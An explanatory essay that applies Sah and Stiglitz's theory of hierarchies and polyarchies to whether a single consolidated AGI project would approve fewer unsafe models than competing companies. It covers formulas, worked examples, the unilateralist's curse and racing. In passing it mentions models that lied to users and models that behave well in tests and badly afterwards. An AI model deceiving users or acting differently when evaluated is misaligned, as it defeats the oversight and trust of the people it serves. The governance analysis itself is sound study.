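# Hierarchies, polyarchies and decision errors: would a single AGI project approve fewer unsafe models?

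## How the arrangement of reviewers changes an organization's mistakes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and each decides for itself which models to train, use and release. One proposal in AI governance would replace these separate efforts with a consolidated project, a single organization that trains all frontier models (the most capable of the day) in a country or group of countries. The question here is only whether a single project would approve fewer unsafe models than several separate projects would. An unsafe model is one whose training, internal use or release would do more harm than good.

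Economists have a theory of organizations in which fallible people approve or reject projects. Its central result is that how those people are arranged changes which mistakes the organization makes, even if nobody's judgment gets better or worse.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) uses "project" as shorthand for investment opportunities and for ideas that an organization might pursue. An AI model fits that description reasonably well. Before a developer trains or releases a model, someone has to approve or reject it based only on test results and past experience, and the tests cover a small part of what the model will encounter in use. An investor judging a business plan is in a similar position. Both will reject some projects that would have worked out well and approve some that go badly.

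### Bureaus in series, firms in parallel

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory to compare central planning with markets. They set it out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1984 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1986. They were arguing against the Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem, an older result which held that a market economy and a socialist economy that uses prices behave in essentially the same way. In the models behind that theorem, nobody makes mistakes, and a manager looks up the right production technique in a book of blueprints. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz start instead from the premise that "to err is human" and ask how different systems combine the errors of the people inside them.

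In the model, two bureaus arranged in series represent central planning. The lower bureau examines every project, forwards the ones it approves and discards the rest. The upper bureau examines only the forwarded projects, and a project goes ahead only if the upper bureau also approves it. Two firms arranged in parallel represent a market. Each project arrives at one of the firms at random and goes ahead if that firm approves it. If the firm refuses, the project moves to the other firm, which may still approve it. Neither firm examines the same project twice.

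Sah and Stiglitz call each bureau or firm a "screen". This section uses the plainer word "reviewer" for any person, team or whole body that judges a project. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one reviewer's approval is enough. (Political scientists, following Robert Dahl, use "polyarchy" for a form of government that spreads power over many people.) Real institutions can be closer to one arrangement than the other without fitting either exactly. For example, Sah describes an economy with very few venture capitalists as more hierarchical than one with many, because an inventor has fewer people to ask for funding.

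Either arrangement can make two kinds of error. An omission error means rejecting a project that the organization should have approved, here a safe model. A commission error means approving a project that it should have rejected, here an unsafe model. These terms are harder to mix up than the others in the literature, which are inconsistent. Sah and Stiglitz borrow "Type I" and "Type II" from statistics and use Type I for rejecting a good project. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply the theory to panels of AI models and number the errors the other way round. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), on combining human and machine judgments, calls omission errors false negatives and commission errors false positives.

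### The acceptance formulas

Suppose each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the pass rate. In a two-layer hierarchy, the project goes ahead only if both layers approve it, which happens with probability p². In a polyarchy of two firms, the first firm to see the project approves it with probability p. If that firm refuses, which happens with probability 1 − p, the other firm approves it with probability p. The project therefore goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

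*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026), a study of how firms combine their members' preferences, gives the example of two people who each have a 50% chance of approving a project. If both must agree, the chance of approval falls to 25%. If either can go ahead alone, the formula for a polyarchy gives a 75% chance, although the people are the same in both cases.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the formulas to any number of reviewers:

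- A hierarchy of n reviewers approves a project with probability pⁿ, since all n must say yes.
- A polyarchy of n reviewers approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, since the project fails only if all n say no.

Hierarchies and polyarchies can be treated as the extreme cases of a committee whose consensus level, the number of approvals it requires, can be anything from one to n, the number of members.

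A polyarchy always approves more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) prove this in words in a revised draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. A polyarchy without its second firm and a hierarchy without its upper bureau are each a single reviewer, and they approve the same share of projects. When the second firm is added back, it approves at least some of the projects the first refused. When the upper bureau is added back, it refuses at least some of the projects the lower one forwarded. The polyarchy therefore approves more than a single reviewer would, and the hierarchy approves less. The proof doesn't depend on how a good project is defined, so it applies equally to safe and unsafe models.

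If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, a polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree. Both arrangements make the same decision when the reviewers agree, but when they disagree, a polyarchy approves the project and a hierarchy rejects it.

The gap is widest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Perfect reviewers would pass every safe model and no unsafe one, so the two arrangements would approve the same models. Sah and Stiglitz think economists had neglected the subject because much of the earlier literature assumed that people undertake the projects worth undertaking. For AI, the arrangement therefore matters most for models whose safety is hard to judge. If safety tests became very good, the number of projects would matter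 much less, at least for honest mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose that developers submit 100 candidate models, 80 safe and 20 unsafe. Each reviewer passes a safe model with probability p1 = 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability p2 = 0.2. These figures are invented, and the results are averages over many such batches, so they include fractions of a model.

A single reviewer approves 72 safe models (80 × 0.9) and 4 unsafe ones (20 × 0.2).

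In a two-layer hierarchy, those 76 models go to a second reviewer, who approves nine-tenths of the safe ones and one-fifth of the unsafe ones. The hierarchy therefore approves 64.8 safe models and 0.8 unsafe ones. In a two-member polyarchy, the 76 approvals stand, and the 24 rejected models, 8 safe and 16 unsafe, go to the other reviewer. That reviewer approves 7.2 of the safe ones and 3.2 of the unsafe ones, so the polyarchy approves 79.2 safe models and 7.2 unsafe ones in total.

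| Arrangement | Safe models approved (of 80) | Omission errors | Commission errors (of 20 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 72 | 8 | 4 |
| Hierarchy of 2 | 64.8 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Hierarchy of 3 | 58.3 | 21.7 | 0.16 |
| Hierarchy of 5 | 47.2 | 32.8 | 0.01 |
| Polyarchy of 2 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Polyarchy of 3 | 79.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Polyarchy of 5 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |

With these numbers, the polyarchy of two makes nine times as many commission errors as the hierarchy of two, while the hierarchy makes nineteen times as many omission errors. Which does better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is.

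Moving from two independent firms to a two-layer hierarchy involves two changes, which the table shows separately. Replacing the two firms with a single reviewer removes an unsafe model's second chance of approval, and commission errors fall from 7.2 to 4. Adding an upper layer requires a second approval, and they fall again, from 4 to 0.8. Each step removes 3.2 unsafe approvals. (With two reviewers the steps are always equal, because each has the size p(1 − p).) A merger that left one reviewer in charge of everything, without the extra layer, would therefore achieve only half of the reduction.

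The errors are more lopsided in the rows with more reviewers. Five firms that each reject four in five unsafe models will, between them, approve 13.4 of the 20. As the number of firms grows, the chance that at least one approves a given model approaches one, however bad the model is. In a hierarchy, the third layer stops another 0.64 unsafe models but also rejects another 6.5 safe ones. By the fifth layer, the organization is rejecting two in five safe models, and almost no unsafe ones are left to catch.

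A polyarchy still filters out some unsafe models. A fifth of the candidates are unsafe, but the unsafe share of approved models is about 8% for the polyarchy of two, about 5% for the single reviewer and about 1% for the hierarchy of two. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that both arrangements improve on the pool they start with, so long as reviewers have some ability to tell good from bad.

Reviews also take time and money. In the example, the hierarchy of two carries out 176 reviews, 100 at the lower layer and 76 at the upper. The polyarchy needs 124, because the first reviewer approves most candidates and only the rest go to the second. If reviewers passed fewer than half of the candidates, the hierarchy would need fewer reviews than the polyarchy. The time and money required rule out perfect review. The idea of perfect review goes back to reliability engineering, where *Reliable circuits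 using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) showed that enough undependable relays, arranged in the right pattern, can make a dependable circuit. Sah doubts that the theorem is of much use to organizations, because complete reliability takes an infinite number of components, and therefore an infinite cost, and because people, unlike relays, also garble what they tell each other.

### What the formulas assume

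The arithmetic is simple because it leaves a lot out. Most disputes over what it implies for AI are about one of its assumptions.

The formulas hold pass rates fixed, so a reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models whether or not someone else will check the decision. Sah and Stiglitz regarded this as a first step. In the same papers, they let each reviewer choose a cut-off, the lowest observed quality at which the reviewer says yes, taking the rest of the organization into account. One possible reason a reviewer might want to do this is that earlier decisions change the share of unsafe models under review. In the example, about one in twenty models that reach the hierarchy's upper layer is unsafe, compared with two in three of those that one firm has refused and another is now considering.

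They also treat errors as independent, as the revised draft of 1985 says in a footnote. In the example, the upper layer therefore catches 80% of the unsafe models that the lower layer missed, the same rate as for unsafe models in general. But if the lower layer missed a hazard because nobody has yet devised a test for it, the upper layer will probably miss it too. Mistakes that reviewers tend to make on the same projects are called correlated errors. In the extreme case, where the reviewers always agree, the hierarchy and the polyarchy both approve 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so the arrangement makes no difference. Li and Hai found that the errors of AI models used as reviewers often fall on the same cases.

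Assuming that the reviewers are equally good is another simplification, though probably a less serious one. If one reviewer passes 10% of unsafe models and the other 30%, the average is still 20%, but the polyarchy approves 7.4 unsafe models instead of 7.2, and the hierarchy approves 0.6 instead of 0.8. The gap widens a little, and the hierarchy still approves fewer. A systematic difference in reviewer quality between the two arrangements would matter more, for instance if a merged project could hire better reviewers than separate companies can, or if it ended up with worse ones.

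The formulas also take the set of projects as given, so both arrangements face the same 80 safe and 20 unsafe candidates. Sah and Stiglitz point out that people who invent projects respond to their chances of approval, so over time a strict organization and a lenient one will receive different proposals. They also assume that the value of one project does not depend on which others go ahead. This assumption fits AI poorly, because one company's release may push another to hurry, or a single bad model could do damage that far outweighs the benefits of many good ones. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, they concede that such interactions may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

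Finally, the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Reviewers disagree because they have seen different evidence, and they tell each other only yes or no. The formulas don't cover a reviewer who knows that an AI model is dangerous but approves it because the company needs the revenue. Csaszar and Eklund later studied groups whose members have different preferences and found a similar pattern. On each choice, a group that requires unanimity behaves roughly like its most reluctant member, and a polyarchy behaves roughly like its keenest.

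### From bureaus and firms to AI projects

Treating a consolidated project as a hierarchy and competing companies as a polyarchy is only approximate. A company that decides against releasing a model does not give it to a rival to review. But ideas, such as a training method or a kind of capability, do spread between companies, so if one declines to build a certain type of model, another may build something close to it. Sah and Stiglitz described this sort of case, in which one firm rejects an idea for a new product and another takes it up. The "candidate model" in the example is therefore best understood as a type of model that any of the developers could produce. If some developers could not produce it, the polyarchy has fewer effective members than it has companies, and the table overstates its commission errors.

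The comparison also depends on each organization's internal structure. Sah and Stiglitz remark that large firms often deal with one another as a polyarchy while each resembles a hierarchy internally. An AI company may require several teams to sign off on a release. A consolidated project could let any one of its divisions approve a release alone, which would make it a polyarchy internally.

All this is compatible with three views of a merger. The first is that a consolidated project would approve fewer unsafe models, because several layers of reviewers would have to approve each one and there would be no more lenient reviewer elsewhere. Supporters of several independent projects reply that a chain of approvals rejects too many safe models, and that independent reviewers have reason to be stricter when they know nobody will check their decisions. The third view is that approval rules matter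 more than the number of projects, since a single project can be lenient and a strict rule can bind several projects.

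## The case for one project with several layers of approval

Supporters of a consolidated project can argue that several competing companies are riskier than one, even if each reviews its own models carefully. If five companies each require two approvals before a model goes ahead, each company is a hierarchy, but the five together form a polyarchy because none needs another's consent.

Suppose also that each company has one unsafe candidate. With the pass rate of 0.2 from the worked example, both layers of a company approve its candidate with probability 0.2², or 4%. The probability that all five companies reject theirs is 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, so there is an 18.5% chance that at least one unsafe model goes ahead. For a single project with the same two layers and one unsafe candidate, the chance is 4%. Each company stops 96% of unsafe models, as the single project does, so the extra risk comes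 from the number of companies. In general, n companies with m layers each approve at least one unsafe model with probability 1 − (1 − p2ᵐ)ⁿ, which is close to n × p2ᵐ when that product is small.

A regulator could reduce the risk without a merger by requiring a third layer of approval in every company. Each company would then have a 0.8% chance of approving its unsafe candidate, and the risk across all five would be 3.9%, about the same as for the merged project. The five companies would also lose fewer safe models. Of the 100 candidates in the worked example, five companies with three layers each approve 79.9 of the 80 safe models between them and 0.8 of the 20 unsafe ones, while a merged project with two layers approves the same number of unsafe models but only 64.8 safe ones.

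However, whether regulation matches merger depends on the number of companies and how often reviewers pass unsafe models. Here, one extra layer is enough because there are five companies and reviewers pass one unsafe model in five, so the layer divides each company's risk by five. If unsafe models were harder to recognize and reviewers passed half of them, two extra layers would divide the risk by only four, which is not quite enough.

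| Arrangement | Risk if reviewers pass 20% of unsafe models | Risk if they pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One project, two layers | 4% | 25% |
| One project, three layers | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Five companies, two layers each | 18.5% | 76.3% |
| Five companies, three layers each | 3.9% | 48.7% |
| Five companies, four layers each | 0.8% | 27.6% |

A merged project could add layers too, and its risk is always lower when the number of layers is equal. But in the table it has only one unsafe candidate. If it took over all five companies' candidates and reviewed each one separately, its risk with two layers would be 18.5% again.

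### AGI projects as separate gambles

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes merging Western AGI development (in practice, mostly in the US) because a merger would concentrate power. A reader argued the opposite in the comments on the copy posted to LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, which act as their developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance of drawing at least one misaligned AI. At the reader's illustrative 5% risk per draw, five independent draws carry a 22.6% risk.

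More draws also mean more aligned AIs, so the argument needs a reason why the bad draws matter more. It isn't enough that a misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good. If harms and benefits added up, and one draw was worth making on balance, five draws would be five times as good. The reader answered that an aligned AI would give people little protection from a misaligned one that another project built three months later, because attacking is easier than defending. People are easy to kill, threats against a small number of them might be enough to gain power, and engineered pandemics seem to favor the attacker. If a second aligned AI also adds little to what the first can do, each further draw adds as much risk as the first but little benefit.

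The reader therefore wanted a controlled process with few draws. Developers would inspect each AI carefully, use any aligned one for research on alignment, and build another only when they were confident it would be aligned too. Racing would make things worse, since hurried companies cut corners and build more systems. But the argument doesn't depend on racing, because five unhurried companies would still make more draws than one.

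One of the note's authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment, and was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one in a world with powerful aligned systems. A co-author added that one responsible project might help all the others, but accepted that a single project could become the better option once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. Later, having become more worried about racing, the co-author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. On that view, most of a merger's benefit might come from reducing the number of projects to two.

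The urn argument is about the number of attempts, which may not fall when the number of projects does. In the same discussion, one of the note's authors illustrated how hard a merged project would be to secure by imagining a government-backed project of 1,000 people that replaced three companies of 100 each. A project of that size could try many more designs than any of the old companies. With ten unsafe candidates and two layers of review, its risk would be 33.5%, higher than for the five companies in the table. A merger reduces this kind of risk only if someone also limits how many systems the project builds.

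A regulator could set such a limit for several companies. The reader expected regulation to go badly, and argued that any version that worked would amount to centralization, since a central body would decide who could train which models. The co-author replied that the note used "centralized" only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The dispute is partly about words, because a licensing body that controlled every large training run would reduce the number of draws whether or not the companies under it stayed separate.

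### The unilateralist's curse

The more people who can carry out a project, the more likely a mistake becomes, even if nobody attempts more than one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. Their real examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and became a notorious pest.

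In the paper's model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if the initiative would do more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. A single agent undertakes a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

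This is the polyarchy formula with a pass rate that depends on how bad the project is. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a project's true value is −1, the chance that somebody acts is 16% with one agent, about 50% with four and 58% with five. If its true value is −2, the chance is 11% with five agents. The curse is worst for projects that are harmful but not obviously so. The pass rates in the worked example correspond to true values of about −0.84 for unsafe models and 1.28 for safe ones.

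None of this requires selfish or biased agents. If many people estimate the same quantity, their average tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it, and the most optimistic agent is the one who acts. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that everybody else at the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner did, so the winner may have paid too much.

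The curse is about many actors judging the same act, while the urn argument is about many separate acts. If five companies pooled their evidence and always reached the same verdict, the curse would disappear, but their five training runs would still be five gambles. But a dangerous training method might turn out the same way whoever used it. Using it five times would then be a single gamble, though five companies would have five chances to misjudge it. The 18.5% figure covers both cases if the reviewers' errors are independent.

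A merger would remove the unilateralist's curse among the companies that joined it, because one body would decide for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes a group's bias toward action. But their argument doesn't support adding layers of approval inside the merged project. They point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an initiative, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If five reviewers must all approve a project whose true value is 1, they reject it 58% of the time, as often as five independent agents go ahead with one whose value is −1. The curse is therefore a reason to have one decision-maker, but the case for several layers also needs the premise that approving an unsafe model is much worse than rejecting a safe one.

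Independent agents could also correct for the curse by being more cautious. In an example where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. When four agents follow this rule, the chance that at least one undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while an initiative worth 1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. A single agent who acts on any positive estimate does worse on both counts, undertaking the bad initiative 16% of the time and the good one 84%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a problem even for agents who allow for their own fallibility.

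This correction would be hard for AI companies to apply, because each would need to know roughly how many others could build the same model and care more about the common good than its own revenue. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, and suggest simpler remedies such as sharing evidence or holding a majority vote. Competing companies could adopt either without merging, but they would have to share commercial secrets or accept being outvoted.

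Other critics think that unilateral action has done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that their advice to hold back might not have improved history on the whole. For instance, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. The second reply seems more relevant to AI, because Ellsberg had to defy the institutions around him, whereas an AI company that goes ahead with a model usually has investors and customers urging it on.

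### Stopping thresholds and domestic racing

The calculations so far assume that a company's reviewers are as strict as a merged project's would be. Competition may make them less strict, since a company that delays a model could lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US should merge its AGI projects, but sees one clear advantage to merging them. A merged project could set a single list of thresholds, meaning dangerous capabilities that would require it to stop until it had adequate safeguards. It need not fear that a domestic rival with weaker thresholds would overtake it. Companies have published their own thresholds, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

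Even moderate pressure of this kind would greatly increase the risk. Suppose racing leads each reviewer to pass 30% of unsafe models instead of 20%. The risk for five companies with two layers each then roughly doubles, from 18.5% to 37.6%. Adding a third layer at each company lowers it to 12.8%, which is still about three times the risk of a merged project whose reviewers don't face this pressure.

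OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has described the pressure from inside a company. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Companies asked for regulation rather than a merger. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted government-backed rules that would hold every company to the same terms at the same time, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Such rules could provide the shared thresholds that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, if a regulator could enforce them.

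Forethought gives two other reasons why a merger might reduce domestic racing less than it first appears. Teams inside a single project may race each other. Competition can also reward safety, since companies have reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. The reader who proposed the urn argument later became more doubtful that customers would reward safety, because several companies had released models that lied to users, and many people, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the note's authors agreed but changed their view only slightly, because they expected that a government-led project would not do much better by default.

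Much therefore depends on whether regulation works. Forethought thinks governments could feasibly control the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but lists this among its judgments most likely to be wrong, because good regulation is hard in such a new field. A government that couldn't write or enforce sound rules for five companies might also run a single project badly, so a merger doesn't avoid this difficulty.

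### Racing against a foreign project

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Merging the American companies would end only the first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. The leaders of a merged American project would have the same reason to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that when tests are inconclusive, the project's leaders may tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear that adversaries will overtake them.

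*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger need not deter either country from trying to go first. If an AI catastrophe would harm both countries whichever of them caused it, neither can escape the danger by letting the other go first. The shared loss then cancels out when each country compares going first with coming second, so only the fear of losing affects its choice.

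A merger could still help if it gave the US a larger lead. As Forethought explains, a country further ahead has less reason to hurry, and an American project that combined all the companies' computing power might get far enough ahead to pause when AI became most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so more quickly and efficiently. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Even with a larger lead, pausing might be politically harder, because a government that had merged the companies to beat China would have to explain why it was stopping. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China, although it accepts that China may not have enough computing power to keep up.

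In the worked example, five American companies and one Chinese project each have one unsafe candidate and two layers of review, and each layer passes 20% of unsafe models. The chance that at least one unsafe model goes ahead is 21.7%. Merging the American companies leaves two projects and lowers the chance to 7.8%. But if the merger also intensified the race between the two countries, reviewers on both sides might become more lenient. The whole benefit would disappear once each layer passed about 34% of unsafe models.

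Regulation can do less about this second race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that governments can sometimes control races to the bottom within their own borders, but controlling them between states is much harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone follows national law, the curse moves from companies to countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

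For these reasons, a participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the case for combining the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging the American projects with each other. One of the note's authors thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses instead on a coalition of democracies that includes the US, which could end the competition among its members but would leave China outside.

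## The case for several independent projects

Sah and Stiglitz, the economists who devised the theory, leaned toward polyarchies. In their 1984 paper, they worked out when each arrangement makes more profit, and they thought the conditions that favor polyarchy were more plausible. In their setting a bad project mostly loses money, so their view may not carry over to AI.

### When a second chance beats a second hurdle

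A two-layer hierarchy and a two-member polyarchy reach different decisions only when their reviewers disagree. In those cases the polyarchy approves the project and the hierarchy rejects it, so the difference in profit equals the total value of the contested projects.

Let N be the number of candidates, a the share that are good, x1 the gain from a good project and x2 the loss from a bad one. Since two reviewers disagree about a project with probability 2p(1 − p), the contested projects include 2N × a × p1(1 − p1) good ones, each worth x1, and 2N × (1 − a) × p2(1 − p2) bad ones, each costing x2. The polyarchy's profit exceeds the hierarchy's by

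2N[p1(1 − p1)a·x1 − p2(1 − p2)(1 − a)x2].

If half the candidates are good and the stakes are equal (x1 = x2), the polyarchy does better when p1(1 − p1) is larger than p2(1 − p2). Since reviewers approve good projects more often than bad ones, this happens exactly when p1 + p2 is below 1, meaning that a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one. As Sah explains, it is then better to give rejected projects a second review than to require one for approved projects.

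The pass rates in the worked example add up to 1.1, which slightly favours the hierarchy, but the high share of safe candidates, four in five, matters more. The reviewers disagree about 14.4 safe models and 6.4 unsafe ones, all of which the polyarchy approves and the hierarchy rejects. If each unsafe approval cancels the benefit of one safe approval, the polyarchy does better by the equivalent of 8 safe approvals. The hierarchy would do better if fewer than 64% of the candidates were safe, or if an unsafe model did much more harm than a safe one does good.

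The table gives safe approvals minus unsafe approvals for 100 candidates. It also includes stricter reviewers, who pass 70% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones.

| Candidates | Pass rates (safe, unsafe) | Hierarchy of 2 | Single reviewer | Polyarchy of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 safe, 20 unsafe | 0.9, 0.2 | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 0.9, 0.2 | 38.5 | 35 | 31.5 |
| 80 safe, 20 unsafe | 0.7, 0.1 | 39 | 54 | 69 |
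| 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 0.7, 0.1 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

With the stricter reviewers, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy even when half the candidates are unsafe. Two of these reviewers in a chain reject about half of all safe models, which is a large loss for the sake of stopping the few unsafe ones that a single reviewer would have approved.

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchy were more plausible because, in common experience, unprofitable ideas are plentiful and profitable ones are scarce. At fixed pass rates, a scarcity of good projects favors hierarchy. But reviewers who know that most proposals are bad have reason to be strict, and strictness favors polyarchy. In one of their examples, where reviewers choose their own cut-offs, the effect of strictness was larger, and the polyarchy made more profit whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. When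 more than half were good, the hierarchy did better. Their reasoning therefore doesn't support having several projects if most candidate models are safe, as the worked example assumes.

They also expected the worst projects to lose far more than the best could gain. Surprisingly, this favors polyarchy in their model if the projects' average value and spread stay the same. The chance of approval falls steadily as a project gets worse, so reviewers usually agree to reject the disastrous ones and disagree mostly about middling ones. For AI, this would be reassuring only if the most dangerous models were also the easiest to recognize. Most reviewers could approve a disastrous model if it behaved well in tests and badly afterwards.

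### What developers propose

Sah and Stiglitz also modeled how inventors respond to their chances of approval. The inventors receive a fixed fee for each project and a bonus for each one that goes ahead. They can produce more good projects only by producing fewer bad ones.

In the worked example, a safe model has an 81% chance of approval in the hierarchy and an unsafe one has a 4% chance, so safe models are about twenty times as likely to earn the bonus. In the polyarchy the chances are 99% and 36%, so safe models are less than three times as likely to earn it. A research team that cared only about getting its models approved would have much more reason to make them safe if it worked in the hierarchy.

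A fixed fee weakens this effect, because inventors who earn something either way pay more attention to the difference between the two chances than to their ratio. But polyarchy attracts a better mix of proposals only if p1 + p2 is below 1 and the fee is more than p1p2/(1 − p1 − p2) times the bonus. The worked example fails the first condition. With the stricter reviewers, a fee above 35% of the bonus would be enough. AI researchers earn salaries whether or not their models reach the public, so the fee may be large enough, but it is less clear whether their reviewers are strict enough.

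The case for several projects is stronger for unfamiliar ideas. Sah conjectures that reviewers are especially likely to reject very good projects when they have few past examples to compare them with. Even experts find it hard to explain such projects to each other, and personal biases may count for more. If each reviewer would approve an unusual but safe design with probability 0.3, a two-layer hierarchy would approve it 9% of the time, two independent firms 51% of the time and five firms 83% of the time. Inventors who expect rejection may stop proposing such designs, partly because seeing an idea put into practice is often much of the reward.

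Sah's examples come from business and academic publishing. When photocopying became feasible, almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one company or one journal, photocopiers might never have been sold and the paper might never have been published. But such examples are easier to find than cases where one company backed a bad idea that all the others had turned down, because few people remember those.

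Sah also warns about large organizations in which the technical, marketing and financial departments can each veto a project. An innovation then has to satisfy all of them, including departments that may understand it poorly. A merged AI project that gave separate vetoes to its security, legal and research staff would have the same problem. A large AI company might too, but a rival could still adopt an idea that it rejected.

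Readers of Forethought's note on LessWrong disagreed about whether fusion power illustrates the danger. One argued that many groups were making quick progress in the 1960s, until a faction that wanted to build ever larger tokamaks (doughnut-shaped reactors) won government funding and kept it for about half a century. As a result, this reader argued, far better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that the field probably centralized because fusion was hard. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe the benefits of a project that never went ahead. For the same reason, omission errors are harder to learn from than commission errors, which produce failed projects that people can study.

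### Who runs a single project

A merger would also give more power to whoever led the merged project. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that when managers appoint other managers over time, the quality of managers varies more if fewer people make the appointments. Someone with authority over many appointments does a lot of good or a lot of damage, depending on whether they are very capable or very incapable.

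For example, suppose there are five leaders, each either good or bad at the job. A good leader picks a good successor 80% of the time, and a bad leader does so 20% of the time. If each leader picks only their own successor, all five will be bad about 3% of the time in the long run. If one of them picks all five successors, all five will be bad about 16% of the time. The chance that all five are good also rises from about 3% to 16%, and the average number of good leaders stays the same.

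Greater variation in quality can lower performance even when the average stays the same. Sah gives the case of an organization in which each additional good manager adds less than the one before. Going from no good managers to one then helps more than going from four to five, so the organization loses more performance in periods with few good managers than it gains in periods with many.

Sah makes a similar argument about political authority. He compares a society's rulers to investment managers who each control an equal share of its wealth. If they all come at random from the same pool, reducing their number leaves the average return unchanged but makes returns more volatile. A country with a single ruler may get Lee Kuan Yew, whom many people credit with Singapore's success, or Idi Amin, who did terrible damage to Uganda. In 1991, people often cited Singapore and South Korea as evidence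 that concentrated authority helps poor countries develop. Sah pointed out that during the previous four decades most developing countries had concentrated authority, and most of them did badly.

The bad periods may also have lasting effects. If a country's credit rating collapses, for example, it may have to shelve projects and pay very high interest for years. Sah therefore thinks that one bad dictator could do enough damage in a short time to outweigh the advantages of a much longer period of central coordination. Those advantages are limited, because coordination depends on people passing on information accurately and everyone has to wait for everyone else's decisions. Delays do more harm when circumstances change quickly, as they do in AI.

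When many people share authority, some of them are more likely to have whatever qualities turn out to matter. Supporters of a merger could reply that a government would choose the leader of such an important project with great care. Sah considers this argument using the examinations for imperial Chinese officials and the rigorous selection of Britain's colonial civil servants. Careful selection is clearly better than bribery or nepotism, but candidates learn how to pass the test, and the qualities a society needs change faster than the tests do.

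Politics could also interfere with careful selection. One reader of Forethought's note concluded that the US government at the time would appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers. Another wondered how competently anyone would manage a centralized project, since progress depends on many small decisions as well as computing power.

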